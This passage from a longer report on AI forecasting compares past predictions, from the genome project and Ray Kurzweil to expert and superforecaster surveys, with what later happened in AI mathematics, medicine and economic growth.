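Sequencing the human genome is a closer comparison for AI in biology. In June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft, President Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected medical treatment to be completely transformed in perhaps 15 or 20 years. The sequencing finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule, but the medical benefits took longer. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested 101 genetic variants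 linked to heart disease in about 19,000 women, and found that the variants did not usefully improve predictions based on ordinary risk factors. Genetics has since helped to treat some cancers and rare diseases, but medical treatment was still far from completely transformed by 2020.

### Kurzweil's predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts by extending exponential trends, as many AI optimists do. He judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Most of them came from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers judge predictions from the same book, they rated 42% true or partly true and 46% false or partly false. Volunteers later judged more than half of the book's predictions for 2019 clearly false.

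Kurzweil's most accurate forecasts were about computing. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and one did in 1997. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seemed extreme in 1999 but is now within the range that experts debate. He was much less accurate about human health. In 1999 he expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, when it was about 79 in the United States.

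### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best system at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. AI passed 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than they expected.

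In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark and two tests of knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But they overestimated progress in one industrial process, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

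The panel made a similar mistake about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 put the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. One of them cited a remark made that summer by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. OpenAI's system produced its Navier–Stokes proof a year later. Some panellists had given low odds because the institute waits at least two years before awarding a prize, so part of the error was about prize procedure rather than mathematics.

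Hassabis came much closer when he said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and its partners were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. The proof appeared after about 20 months, though from a rival company. He also hoped that Isomorphic Labs would start human trials by the end of 2025, but it did not. His nearly correct forecast of AI's ability in mathematics is therefore weak support for his forecast about disease.

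Forecasters also often revise their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), people who publish such dates generally moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The expert panel has also struggled to keep pace with AI progress. In spring 2026, its median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

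### Ability, discovery and benefit

Survey answers depend on wording. Roser (2026) shows this in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* by comparing five American surveys of attitudes to AI. In one that offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it. What a question measures matters at least as much. Sacher and colleagues asked about AI's ability to make a discovery, but in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether AI in medicine would improve patients' health. Opinion was split, and only about three in ten thought AI could improve access to care. People may also want a result without expecting it. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 48% named curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI.

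Forecasts about AI-discovered drugs may not measure faster progress. In LEAP's 2025 survey, experts expected these drugs to account for 5% of sales of recently approved American drugs by 2030 and 25% by 2040, while superforecasters expected 45% by 2040. That share could be high without patients getting any extra drugs if companies used AI to find drugs they would have found anyway.

Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Several thought AI might save more lives by reducing poverty.

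Experts who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Assuming that AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected economic growth of only about 4% a year by 2050. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what such AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. In Anthropic's survey, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap in implied growth. Some of that gap reflects present experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff but only 26% of the public say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less.

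Narasimhan disagrees with the AI companies about how quickly researchers can learn how the body works. He estimates that researchers understand about 5% of what happens in it. He thinks regulators might ask for less testing if researchers could reliably predict how a drug would behave in people, but he expects animal and human trials to remain necessary.

His eight-year timeline would also limit how many new drugs a decade could bring. Even if companies immediately started ten times as many projects, the extra drugs would arrive only in the last two years, and the decade would bring as many new drugs as 28 years at today's rate.
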